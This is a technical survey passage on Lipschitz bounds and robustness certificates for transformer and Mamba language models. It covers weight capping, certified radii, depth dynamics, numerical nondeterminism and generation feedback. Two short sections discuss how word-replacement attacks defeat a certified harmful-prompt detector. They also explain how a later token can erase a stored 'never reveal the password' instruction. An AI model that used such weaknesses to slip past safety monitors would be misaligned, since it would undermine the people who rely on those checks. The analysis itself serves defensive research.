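Qi and colleagues trained a small model on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, to 82.7 per cent accuracy without the usual gradual increase of the learning rate. The model's weight matrices start with norm 1, but nothing in training keeps their norms at 1, so the bound computed at the start doesn't apply to the trained model.

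### Holding the weights down during training

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) keeps the constraint until the end of training. It measures a change by taking the root mean square of the change in each token's coordinates, then the largest value over all tokens. At a fixed width this is the worst-step norm divided by a constant, so the paper's bounds don't grow with the length of the text.

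| Part | Ordinary transformer | LipsFormer | Newhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | query · key, divided by $\sqrt d$ | normalised query · key, times $\tau$ | query · key, divided by $d$ |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation | mean subtraction | none |
| Skip connection | $x+f(x)$ | $x+\alpha f(x)$, small $\alpha$ at first | weighted average |
| Weight norms | free | 1 at the start | capped after every step |

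Two vectors with $d$ coordinates and root mean square 1 have a dot product of at most $d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ therefore allows scores up to 11.3 at $d=128$, while dividing by $d$ keeps them between $-1$ and 1. Under these conditions attention has Lipschitz constant 1 in the queries, keys and values together. One token feeds all three, so Newhouse and colleagues also multiply the output by $1/3$. Attention can hardly concentrate with scores in this range, since no token among a thousand can get more than 0.74 per cent of the weight.

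To cap the weights they rely on Muon, an optimiser that gives all singular values of an update (the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions) about the same known size. If no update has norm above the learning rate $\eta$, ordinary weight decay already enforces a limit. Decay with strength $\lambda$ multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, so the norm $w$ stops growing when

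$$w = (1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta,$$

that is, at $w=1/\lambda$. A decay of 0.1 keeps the norm at or below 10. AdamW, the more common optimiser, offers no such limit on the norm of its updates.

Newhouse and colleagues add the spectral soft cap, which uses matrix multiplications to apply $x-\alpha x^3$ and then $x+\alpha x^3$ to every singular value at once. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.499 and a value of 2 becomes 1.37, so the cap shrinks large values and barely changes small ones. The older method of spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its norm, which shrinks the small values too. Newhouse and colleagues prove that with Muon a suitable $\alpha$ keeps the norm below any chosen limit. In a sweep of 2,400 small training runs, Muon reached lower loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

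### What the bound costs

A small transformer, with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for the public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. Their best loss was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02.

A 145-million-parameter transformer built to be Lipschitz and trained on internet text was much less accurate than the baseline, a heavily optimised version of GPT-2. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

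| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16, four times the training text | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer, re-implemented | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |

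A loss of 5.047 means the model's uncertainty is about that of an even choice among 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The same architecture without weight caps diverged during training.

The bound reaches $10^{264}$ because tokens can grow from layer to layer, and the attention bound grows with token size. With norms of 16, a feed-forward branch can enlarge a token by a factor of $16\times16/1.1289\approx227$, where 1.1289 is the constant by which Newhouse and colleagues divide their activation function. Even at a weight of $1/24$, the connection can enlarge the token about tenfold, so the twelve feed-forward connections alone allow growth by a factor of $10^{12}$. The attention bound contains the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys, so it grows with the square of the token size, and the bounds of successive layers then multiply. In a batch of 393,000 tokens,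 the largest activation found was 160.

Guaranteeing that the outputs move by at most 1 would require fixing the inputs to within $10^{-264}$, but the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$. The true sensitivity is probably many orders of magnitude lower than the bound, as it was for the Mamba blocks. How much lower is unknown, because Newhouse and colleagues report attacks only on an image classifier without attention.

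Even the bound of 10 is too loose to limit the effect of replacing a token. Each embedded token has root mean square at most 1, so replacing one can change the input by up to 2, and the bound then lets the output change by up to 20. But any two outputs differ by at most about 16, because no activation in that model exceeds root mean square 1 and the final layer scales by 8. The bound is informative only for smaller changes to the embeddings.

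The arithmetic for the bounds also has a small gap. Newhouse and colleagues divide the activation function by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that its constant is 1, but then divide the feed-forward constant by 1.1289 again without justification. Correcting this raises the bound by about 6 per cent when all norms are 1, and by a factor of about 4 when they are large. The LipsFormer figure is also too low for long texts, because Newhouse and colleagues set $N$ in the formula above to the head dimension, 128, instead of the number of tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the bound would be about $10^{21}$ times larger.

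### Layers that step downhill

A skip connection need not add to the constant if the branch opposes the change. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build both kinds of layer this way. Their feed-forward layer is

$$x-\tau W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

with $\sigma$ the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Its derivative is $I-\tau W^\top DW$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries 0 or 1. If $\tau\le2/\|W\|^2$, all eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between $-1$ and 1, so the layer never enlarges a change.

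Their attention layer subtracts a weighted average of the transformed context tokens $Ay_j$:

$$x-\eta\sum_j w_j(x)\,Ay_j.$$

The derivative with respect to the query $x$ is $I-\eta\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. The same kind of covariance made ordinary attention steep, but here it is subtracted. If no $Ay_j$ is longer than $R$ and $\eta\le2/R^2$, the layer has Lipschitz constant 1 in the query for any context length. For the tokens $0$, $100$ and $-100$ with $A=1$, the largest allowed $\eta$ is 0.0002, and the slope at the zero token changes from about 6,667 for ordinary attention to $1-0.0002\times6667\approx-0.33$. But the layer can then move the query by at most $0.0002\times100=0.02$, so bringing in much of the context takes many layers or smaller tokens.

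Furuya and colleagues prove that stacks of these layers, with suitable maps at both ends, can approximate, on a bounded set, every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and a fixed Lipschitz constant in the context. They don't show whether training would find a good approximation or how many layers it would need. When the context changes too, as it does in a language model whenever the text changes, they guarantee only that some finite Lipschitz constant exists for a given number of layers and set of inputs.

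### Certified radii

A classifier's Lipschitz constant is useful when it is small relative to the model's margins. If the scores have constant $L$ in Euclidean distance and the winning score leads the next by $m$, no input change smaller than $m/(L\sqrt2)$, the guaranteed radius, can alter the prediction. Dividing all scores by 10 divides both $m$ and $L$ by 10, so the radius stays the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, gives an example with one small photograph. An ordinary convolutional network had a margin of 10.2 on it, but a change of size 0.07 was enough to erase that margin. A network with constant 1 had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

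Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training. The largest certified image models avoid attention. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales to billions of parameters, notes that attention's Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control. The model instead mixes neighbouring positions by applying a shift between multiplications by two orthogonal matrices, which preserves distances exactly.

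Other recent certificates for language transformers don't change this judgement. *WARP* (2026) repairs a text classifier's errors by adjusting inner weights, and proves a radius around each repaired sample. The radius applies to an inner representation, and its constant covers only the part of the network after that point, so the certificate doesn't cover the earlier layers that a changed word would pass through first. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts the blocks of a transformer one at a time and adds up the errors. Its theorem needs a Lipschitz constant for every block. The paper says it cannot prove a constant of 1 for the blocks of real transformers, so it uses local and empirical estimates instead.

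The certified radii also depend on careful arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that one group checked a published certifier with a program-verification tool and found exploitable errors. In a demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42 per cent of test images, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on a larger share of the images. A common flaw is to stop power iteration early when estimating a matrix's norm, which gives a value that is too low. Spectral normalisation has a similar problem in the 145-million-parameter models, where the weights exceed their nominal limit by around 10 per cent.

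### The layer index as time

Some mathematicians treat depth as time, so that each layer is one step and the state is the whole set of token vectors. If all layers share the same weights, one can ask whether this system converges as the number of layers grows.

Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studies

$$x_i^{+}=\frac{x_i+\eta F_V\sum_jA_{ij}x_j}{\big\|x_i+\eta F_V\sum_jA_{ij}x_j\big\|},$$

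where $F_V$ is the value matrix, $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights and $\eta$ sets the weight of the branch. The model has no feed-forward layers, every token attends to every other, and the main results assume that $F_V$ is symmetric with a positive largest eigenvalue. Altafini classifies all the points at which this system can rest. The main attractor is consensus, where all tokens equal the eigenvector of $F_V$ with the most positive eigenvalue. With a single head, a split in which some tokens sit at a point and the rest at its opposite can also be locally stable.

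For even attention weights and a small enough $\eta$, Altafini proves that the tokens reach consensus from almost every start. Near consensus, if $F_V$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2 and $\eta=0.3$, each layer shrinks the differences between tokens by a factor of $1/1.3\approx0.77$, leaving about 0.2 per cent of them after 24 layers. Altafini also tested the weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers share their weights. With the feed-forward part removed and the normalisation simplified, its tokens converged to the predicted consensus point.

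This convergence differs from forgetting along a sequence. A recurrence forgets its initial state while new tokens continue to drive it. In Altafini's system, the initial state is the text and there is no later input, so a model that reached consensus would retain nothing about its prompt except which of two opposite vectors the tokens converged to.

Making tokens more alike and forgetting earlier tokens are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A layer that replaces every token with the average of all tokens makes them identical in one step, yet every output depends on the first token. If each token attends only to itself, its output doesn't depend on earlier tokens at all, but different tokens need not become more alike.

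Convergence in depth doesn't limit sensitivity either. Suppose a single token in the system with eigenvalues 1 and 0.2 starts almost perpendicular to the main eigenvector. Each layer multiplies its small component along that eigenvector by $1.3/1.06\approx1.23$ relative to the rest, so 24 layers magnify a small change about 134 times. Two runs that start only 0.002 apart both converge, but the distance between them grows with depth, and after 60 layers they are at nearly opposite vectors.

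### Loops that keep reading the input

Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, and many of them add the original input again on each pass. The loop can then forget its starting state without losing the text. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, analyse such a loop through its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old. If the vectors entering the normalisation have length at least $R$ and the trained gains are at most $\gamma$, the Jacobian's norm is at most

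$$\frac{\gamma}{R}\big(1+\eta\|J\|\big),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the attention layer. With $\gamma=1$, $\eta=1$ and $R=2$, this is below 1 only if $\|J\|<1$. A long vector entering the normalisation thus damps changes, but the bound needs a guaranteed $R$, just as the Mamba certificate needed a limit on how nearly equal a token's coordinates could be.

Castin and colleagues proved bounds on $\|J\|$ that grow with the number of tokens. Tomihari and Karakida found that the measured norm after normalisation stayed roughly constant as they added tokens to an untrained layer, so the combined bound is loose. They also measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent over the loop, which Halloran and colleagues used for Mamba. The best-performing models had exponents near zero, on the border between convergence and instability, so a certificate that forces fast contraction over depth might exclude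 them.

Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, gives an explicit condition for a one-head loop $Z_{k+1}=\mathcal F(X+Z_k)$ to reach a unique fixed point, where $X$ is the text, $Z$ the state and $\mathcal F$ an attention layer. The condition bounds the derivative by

$$\big(2\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|+c\big)\,\|W_V\|,$$

where $c$ depends on how concentrated the attention is. In one case covered by the theorem, $c$ is the square root of the sum of all squared attention weights. For even attention it equals 1, and with $\|W_V\|=\tfrac12$ the loop contracts if $\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|<\tfrac12$. If each of 1,000 tokens attends to a single token, $c$ is about 31.6 and $\|W_V\|$ must be below 0.032.

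The assumptions are narrow, because the whole text and the whole state must each have Euclidean norm at most 1. In a 1,000-token sequence, a typical token vector can then have a norm of at most about 0.03. Lam trained a loop with only eight coordinates per token to complete repeated patterns in sequences of 1,000 tokens, but its update, $Z_{t+1}=Z_t+\mathcal F(Z_t+X)$, includes a skip connection that the theorem leaves out. The derivative of this update is the identity plus the derivative of $\mathcal F$, so a small derivative of $\mathcal F$ no longer implies contraction.

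## What a certificate could establish for a large model

The published Lipschitz bounds for trained transformers are either too large to use or come with a large loss of accuracy. But many useful claims about a large model don't require a small Lipschitz constant. A user may only want to know that the model won't overflow on a long stream, or that it would give the same answer on another computer.

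### Running past the training length

Suppose a Mamba language model processes a stream far longer than any text in its training data. As shown earlier, the exact update keeps the state between $-M$ and $M$ if the starting state and all the targets lie in that range, a result Humphries and Midgley credit to Horbatko. Interval arithmetic can compute $M$ from the weights, as it did for the order-book models.

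The argument extends to deep models because every block normalises its own input, so the limits for one block hold whatever the blocks below it do. Each block adds a bounded output to the tokens, so if no output coordinate exceeds 50 in any of 24 blocks, the blocks together add at most 1,200 to any coordinate, at any sequence length. For the released code, the argument also needs an upper limit on the timescale, which the same interval calculation supplies. That calculation is mostly matrix multiplications, so it should scale to larger models.

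Softmax attention is even easier to bound, since its output is an average of bounded values. Whether a delta-rule memory stays bounded depends on its update rule, and some can overflow. The main gap for Mamba is low-precision arithmetic, because the proof fails when a transition rounds to 1.

A bounded state may still lie outside the range that occurred in training. In the order-book model with the limited timescale, the slowest cell has a decay rate of 0.912 and the smallest timescale is 0.001. At that timescale, if the cell starts at zero, it covers only 8.7 per cent of the distance to a constant target within a training window of 100 rows, but 99 per cent after 5,000 rows. The readout may then receive a state 11 times larger than any this cell reached in training, and the certificate does not guarantee a good prediction from it.

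### Small numerical errors

People often run large models in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. A proof that the resulting errors stay small has to bound the error of each step, its accumulation in the state, and its effect on the rest of the network. The tools from the order-book models cover all three in principle, but their bounds are far too loose. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number just below 1 by about 0.002. With a certified slope of 9.34 million, the bound on the output change from that error alone is about 19,000.

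Halloran and colleagues' exponent rules out exponential growth of errors within the scan, but not slow accumulation. For whole models, their evidence is a measurement of how accuracy on MMLU changes when pretrained models run in 16-bit formats (FP16 and bfloat16) instead of 32-bit arithmetic. They averaged accuracy over prompts with 0, 1, 3 and 5 worked examples. The fairest comparison for Mamba is with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text.

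They then fine-tuned models of up to about a billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The reference for each model was full fine-tuning in 32-bit arithmetic. The alternatives combined a 16-bit format with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The test also included OpenELM, another family of transformers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

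| | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | not in this test |
| Pretrained, bfloat16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | not in this test |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, bfloat16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Mamba and Pythia were about equally robust before fine-tuning, and both had at least one case in which bfloat16 changed accuracy by more than a point. After fine-tuning, Mamba had the smallest changes, none of them more than a point. This is useful to practitioners because the official Mamba code had warned against training in reduced precision.

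The measurement is only a loose test of the theorem. The theorem assumes fixed weights, so it applies most directly to the pretrained models, where Mamba had no clear advantage. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the comparison of fine-tuned models also includes the effect of LoRA.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many answers change. If 300 of 10,000 answers turn from right to wrong and 310 turn from wrong to right, accuracy rises by only 0.1 percentage points, although 610 answers have changed.

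### The same next token within a radius

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, picks the highest. The guaranteed radius for classifiers from the previous section covers this choice too, with $L$ as the Lipschitz constant of the scores and $m$ as the winner's lead over the runner-up. Its derivation is short. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the vector of scores moves by at most $Lr$. Suppose the winner's score falls by $a$ and the runner-up's rises by $b$. Then $a^2+b^2 \le (Lr)^2$, and the lead shrinks by

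$$a+b \le \sqrt{2(a^2+b^2)} \le \sqrt2\,Lr.$$

The same holds for every other token, since none is closer to the winner than the runner-up. The choice therefore can't change as long as

$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

A margin of 2 means the top prediction is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the runner-up. At this margin, the guaranteed radius is 0.14 for $L = 10$ and $1.4\times10^{-6}$ for $L = 10^6$.

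| Lipschitz constant | Margin 0.01 | Margin 2 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | $7\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0014 | 0.0071 |
| $10^6$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $7\times10^{-6}$ |

When the radius is measured in Euclidean distance over the whole text, all tokens share it. If 1,000 tokens change by equal amounts, a radius of 0.14 covers a change of only 0.0045 in each. Brau and colleagues' general theorem also covers other norms. If the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 and the radius applies to every token separately.

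We lack a usable $L$ for large models. But even a small $L$ gives no useful radius when the top two tokens are nearly tied. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top two tokens in reasoning models often have almost the same probability. A guarantee for a whole answer requires enough margin at every token, so the smallest margin in the answer determines the radius.

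### Enclosing the reachable states

If we could calculate every state that a model can reach from a set of inputs, we could check whether any of them leads to a bad output. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, does this for a small linear classifier that reads a comment one word at a time and labels it toxic or not:

$$x_t = Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t, \qquad s_t = Cx_t+Du_t.$$

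The state has eight coordinates, the transition is the same for every word, and the sign of the final score $s_T$ decides the label. Every coordinate of every word vector may move by up to $\delta$. Thapliyal keeps an interval for each state coordinate. If $w_t$ lists the half-widths of the intervals, then

$$w_t = |A|\,w_{t-1}+\delta\,|B|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where the bars replace each entry by its absolute value and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Let $\|A\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. When it is below 1, each step shrinks the old intervals before the new uncertainty widens them, and starting from a known state no half-width ever exceeds

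$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|_\infty}{1-\|A\|_\infty}.$$

The classifier has a certificate for a comment if the final score interval lies entirely on the correct side of zero. The intervals at successive words form a tube that a developer can plot or monitor.

Thapliyal trained the classifier on 10,000 online comments, once with a penalty that pushes $\|A\|_\infty$ below 1 and once without. The norm was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that received a certificate.

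| Radius $\delta$ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty didn't lower accuracy. Small margins were the main obstacle to higher shares. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of only 0.14, while the half-width of the score interval at $\delta=0.001$ was usually between 0.11 and 0.18.

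Thapliyal presents $\|A\|_\infty<1$ as the exact threshold for certification, but it is only a sufficient condition. Step-by-step intervals record the range of each coordinate and not how the coordinates move together. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = I.$$

This transition rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.85. The absolute values in each row sum to 1.2, so the intervals grow without limit and reach about 580,000 times $\delta$ after 64 steps, but the state never moves by more than about 7.9 times $\delta$ in either coordinate.

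For a fixed linear classifier, the exact half-width of the final score is easy to compute. The score is a weighted sum of all the input coordinates, so its half-width is $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 64 words of 32 coordinates each, this means adding 2,048 weights. Some comments that were not certified for the model without the penalty might pass this test, so the gap between 41 and 59 per cent may partly reflect the method of calculation.

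Thapliyal also built a detector for harmful prompts, with two state-space layers that read the word vectors of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The certificates apply to a separate classifier. Thapliyal states that the reachability analysis doesn't directly carry over to the nonlinear Mamba setting and doesn't cover selection, gating or attention.

A much simpler detector than Thapliyal's, which applies logistic regression to the average of a prompt's word vectors, ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one on three public collections of harmful requests. Thapliyal's detector came close on two and did less well on the third. At its default setting, it also flagged 56 per cent of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

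A probe this simple can have a certificate, although Thapliyal argues that it can't and that the recurrent detector is therefore still worthwhile. The probe's score is $w\cdot\bar u+b$, where $\bar u$ is the average word vector. If no coordinate of any word vector moves by more than $\delta$, no coordinate of the average does either, so the score moves by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s entries. This bound is exact and holds for inputs of any length. Brau and colleagues describe linear classifiers as trivially certifiable for the same reason.

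For a Mamba language model, the nearest result is that each cell stays between $-M$ and $M$. A monitor that checks this range could catch a numerical fault but not a harmful input, because every input keeps the state within the range. A monitor with narrower ranges taken from ordinary text could flag unusual states, but no theorem would link those states to harm.

### Replacing a word

Most people who ask whether a language model is robust mean robust to changes of wording. Thapliyal measured the distances between the toy classifier's word vectors. At a radius of 0.0001, 59 per cent of comments had certificates, but that radius is well below the typical distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest pairs of synonyms. Attacks that replaced individual words still defeated the harmful-prompt detector on direct requests.

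A larger radius would bring a different problem, because a ball that contains every synonym of "safe" may also contain "unsafe". A certificate over that ball would hold only if the model treated the two alike.

Word-level certificates cover sets of word replacements instead of balls. *S-GBT* (2026) lists each word's nearest neighbours and requires the label to stay the same under every combination of replacements. With eight alternatives for each of 20 words, there are $9^{20}$ combinations, about $10^{19}$, so the proof has to bound them together. The exact method for a single attention head also works on sets of this kind, with each token drawn from a list of candidates.

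*CluCERT* (2025) works with complete language models and certifies how many words in a prompt can be replaced without changing the answer. It uses smoothing, which runs the model on many random variants of the prompt and takes a vote. Its experiments used 1,000 variants per input, on tasks that included sentiment, news topics and arithmetic problems. If all 1,000 variants agree, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.3 per cent of all possible variants agree. Replacing a few words in the prompt only partly changes the distribution of variants, so a strong majority remains.

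Smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and treats the model as a black box. However, its guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model. The guarantee covers only replacements from the chosen pool, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole sentence.

### Generated text goes back in

When a model generates text, it adds each chosen token to its input. If it always chooses the token with the highest score, an arbitrarily small change can alter which token is chosen when the top two scores are nearly tied. The next input then differs by the full distance between two token embeddings. The generation loop therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if every layer does.

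A one-number model shows how this undoes contraction. Let

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t+0.5\,s_t,$$

where the "token" $s_t$ is 1 if $h_t$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. For a fixed sequence of tokens, the recurrence halves every gap, and its gain from token to state is 1. But a run that starts at 0.000001 approaches 1, and a run that starts at $-0.000001$ approaches $-1$. A small-gain argument can't rescue the loop, because the step that picks the token has an unlimited slope at zero.

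Rounding is enough to trigger such jumps in practice. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of additions based on the shape of the computation. A prompt may therefore get a different answer when the computer processes it together with other users' prompts, even under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied in 16-bit formats but hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

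*Chaos in reason* (2026) compares two runs of a reasoning model that start from slightly different internal states. The distance between their states shrank while both runs chose the same tokens, then rose quickly once one token differed. This fits the one-number model, in which the layers damp the disturbance, but the loop amplifies it if a near-tie between tokens occurs before it has died out.

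Even smooth feedback, which has no jump, can be unstable. In the artificial setup of *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters receives continuous "soft" tokens in place of a single chosen one, along with a push in a fixed direction inside one layer. For one setting the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so small gaps double about every eight steps and grow about 9,000-fold in 100 steps. The most probable token still repeated a cycle of seven tokens, so the chaos was not visible in the text alone.

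A certificate can still cover the generation loop in a restricted form. Suppose that, for the same preceding text, no score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between two computers. If the margin between the two highest scores exceeds $2\varepsilon$ at every token, both computers choose the same first token, then the same second token, and so on. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the software would only need to recompute tokens with a margin of 0.002 or less, which it could do in higher precision. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) includes a measure for such selective repairs, the share of steps whose margin falls below a threshold. If the certified $\varepsilon$ were a million times too large, every step's margin would fall below the threshold of $2\varepsilon$.

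Small errors in the scores affect random sampling less abruptly than greedy choice, if we compare probabilities rather than individual texts. By the softmax estimate from the attention section, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the scores changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most $\varepsilon/2$. These changes can add up over the text. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the probability that a text of 100 tokens has any given property differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two computers. For 1,000 tokens the limit is 50 points, which is too weak to guarantee much.

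### Stable and wrong

A model that gives the same answer to every question has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies any sensitivity certificate. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate shows that it remains confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

A classifier can have a high certified share and still miss every toxic comment. Suppose that 90 of 100 comments are harmless and a classifier labels every comment harmless. It is right 90 times, and each correct label has a certificate at every radius. Thapliyal's measure counts only correctly classified comments, so the certified share is 100 per cent. Brau and colleagues use the share of all inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, which is 90 per cent here.

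Forgetting can be harmful. Suppose a Mamba model reads an instruction such as "never reveal the password" and keeps it in cells with decay rate 1. A later token with a timescale of 10 shrinks the values in those cells to 0.005 per cent of what they were. Under a contraction certificate, this counts as excellent behaviour, because two runs that start from different states become almost identical in one step, including when only one of them has read the instruction. Even without such a token, a uniform contraction rate limits how long the state can keep the instruction, and so does a floor on the timescale.

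A certificate could instead guarantee retention by placing an upper limit on the timescale. If the decay rate times the timescale never exceeds 0.0001, a cell keeps at least 90 per cent of its old content after 1,000 tokens. But the same limit applies while the model reads the instruction, so fifty tokens could move the cell at most 0.5 per cent of the way to its target, leaving very little to retain. For one cell to write quickly and hold reliably, the certificate has to separate the tokens that may write from those that may not, for example by reserving large timescales for a marker that users can't type. Even then, for the instruction to have an effect, the readout must use what the cell holds, and the model must act on it.

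### The case for narrow guarantees

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. They point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead people to expect more than the mathematics proves. Someone who hears that 59 per cent of a classifier's decisions are certified may not realise that the certificates don't cover typing errors.

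Proponents can reply that they never promised truth or harmlessness. Brau and colleagues define stability separately from correctness and recommend Lipschitz control as a way to limit how far errors spread.

Several uses need the kind of stability guarantee a certificate could provide. A controller with a prescribed gain keeps a machine stable if the machine's own gain is known. A model that reads market data continuously needs a state that can't overflow. An engineer who moves a model to new hardware wants the same outputs as before.

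Narrow guarantees can also support a broader safety argument by extending test results to untested conditions. Suppose the logistic-regression detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful prompts in a test set on one approved computer, and a proof shows that its scores for the same prompt differ by at most 0.01 between any two approved computers. A verdict can then change only for prompts whose score lies within 0.01 of the threshold. If these make up 0.2 per cent of the harmful test prompts, the detector catches at least 98.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts on every approved computer.

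The proof extends the result from one computer to all of them. The 99 per cent figure still comes from measurement, and the argument also assumes, as a matter of judgement, that the test set resembles the prompts real users and attackers will send.
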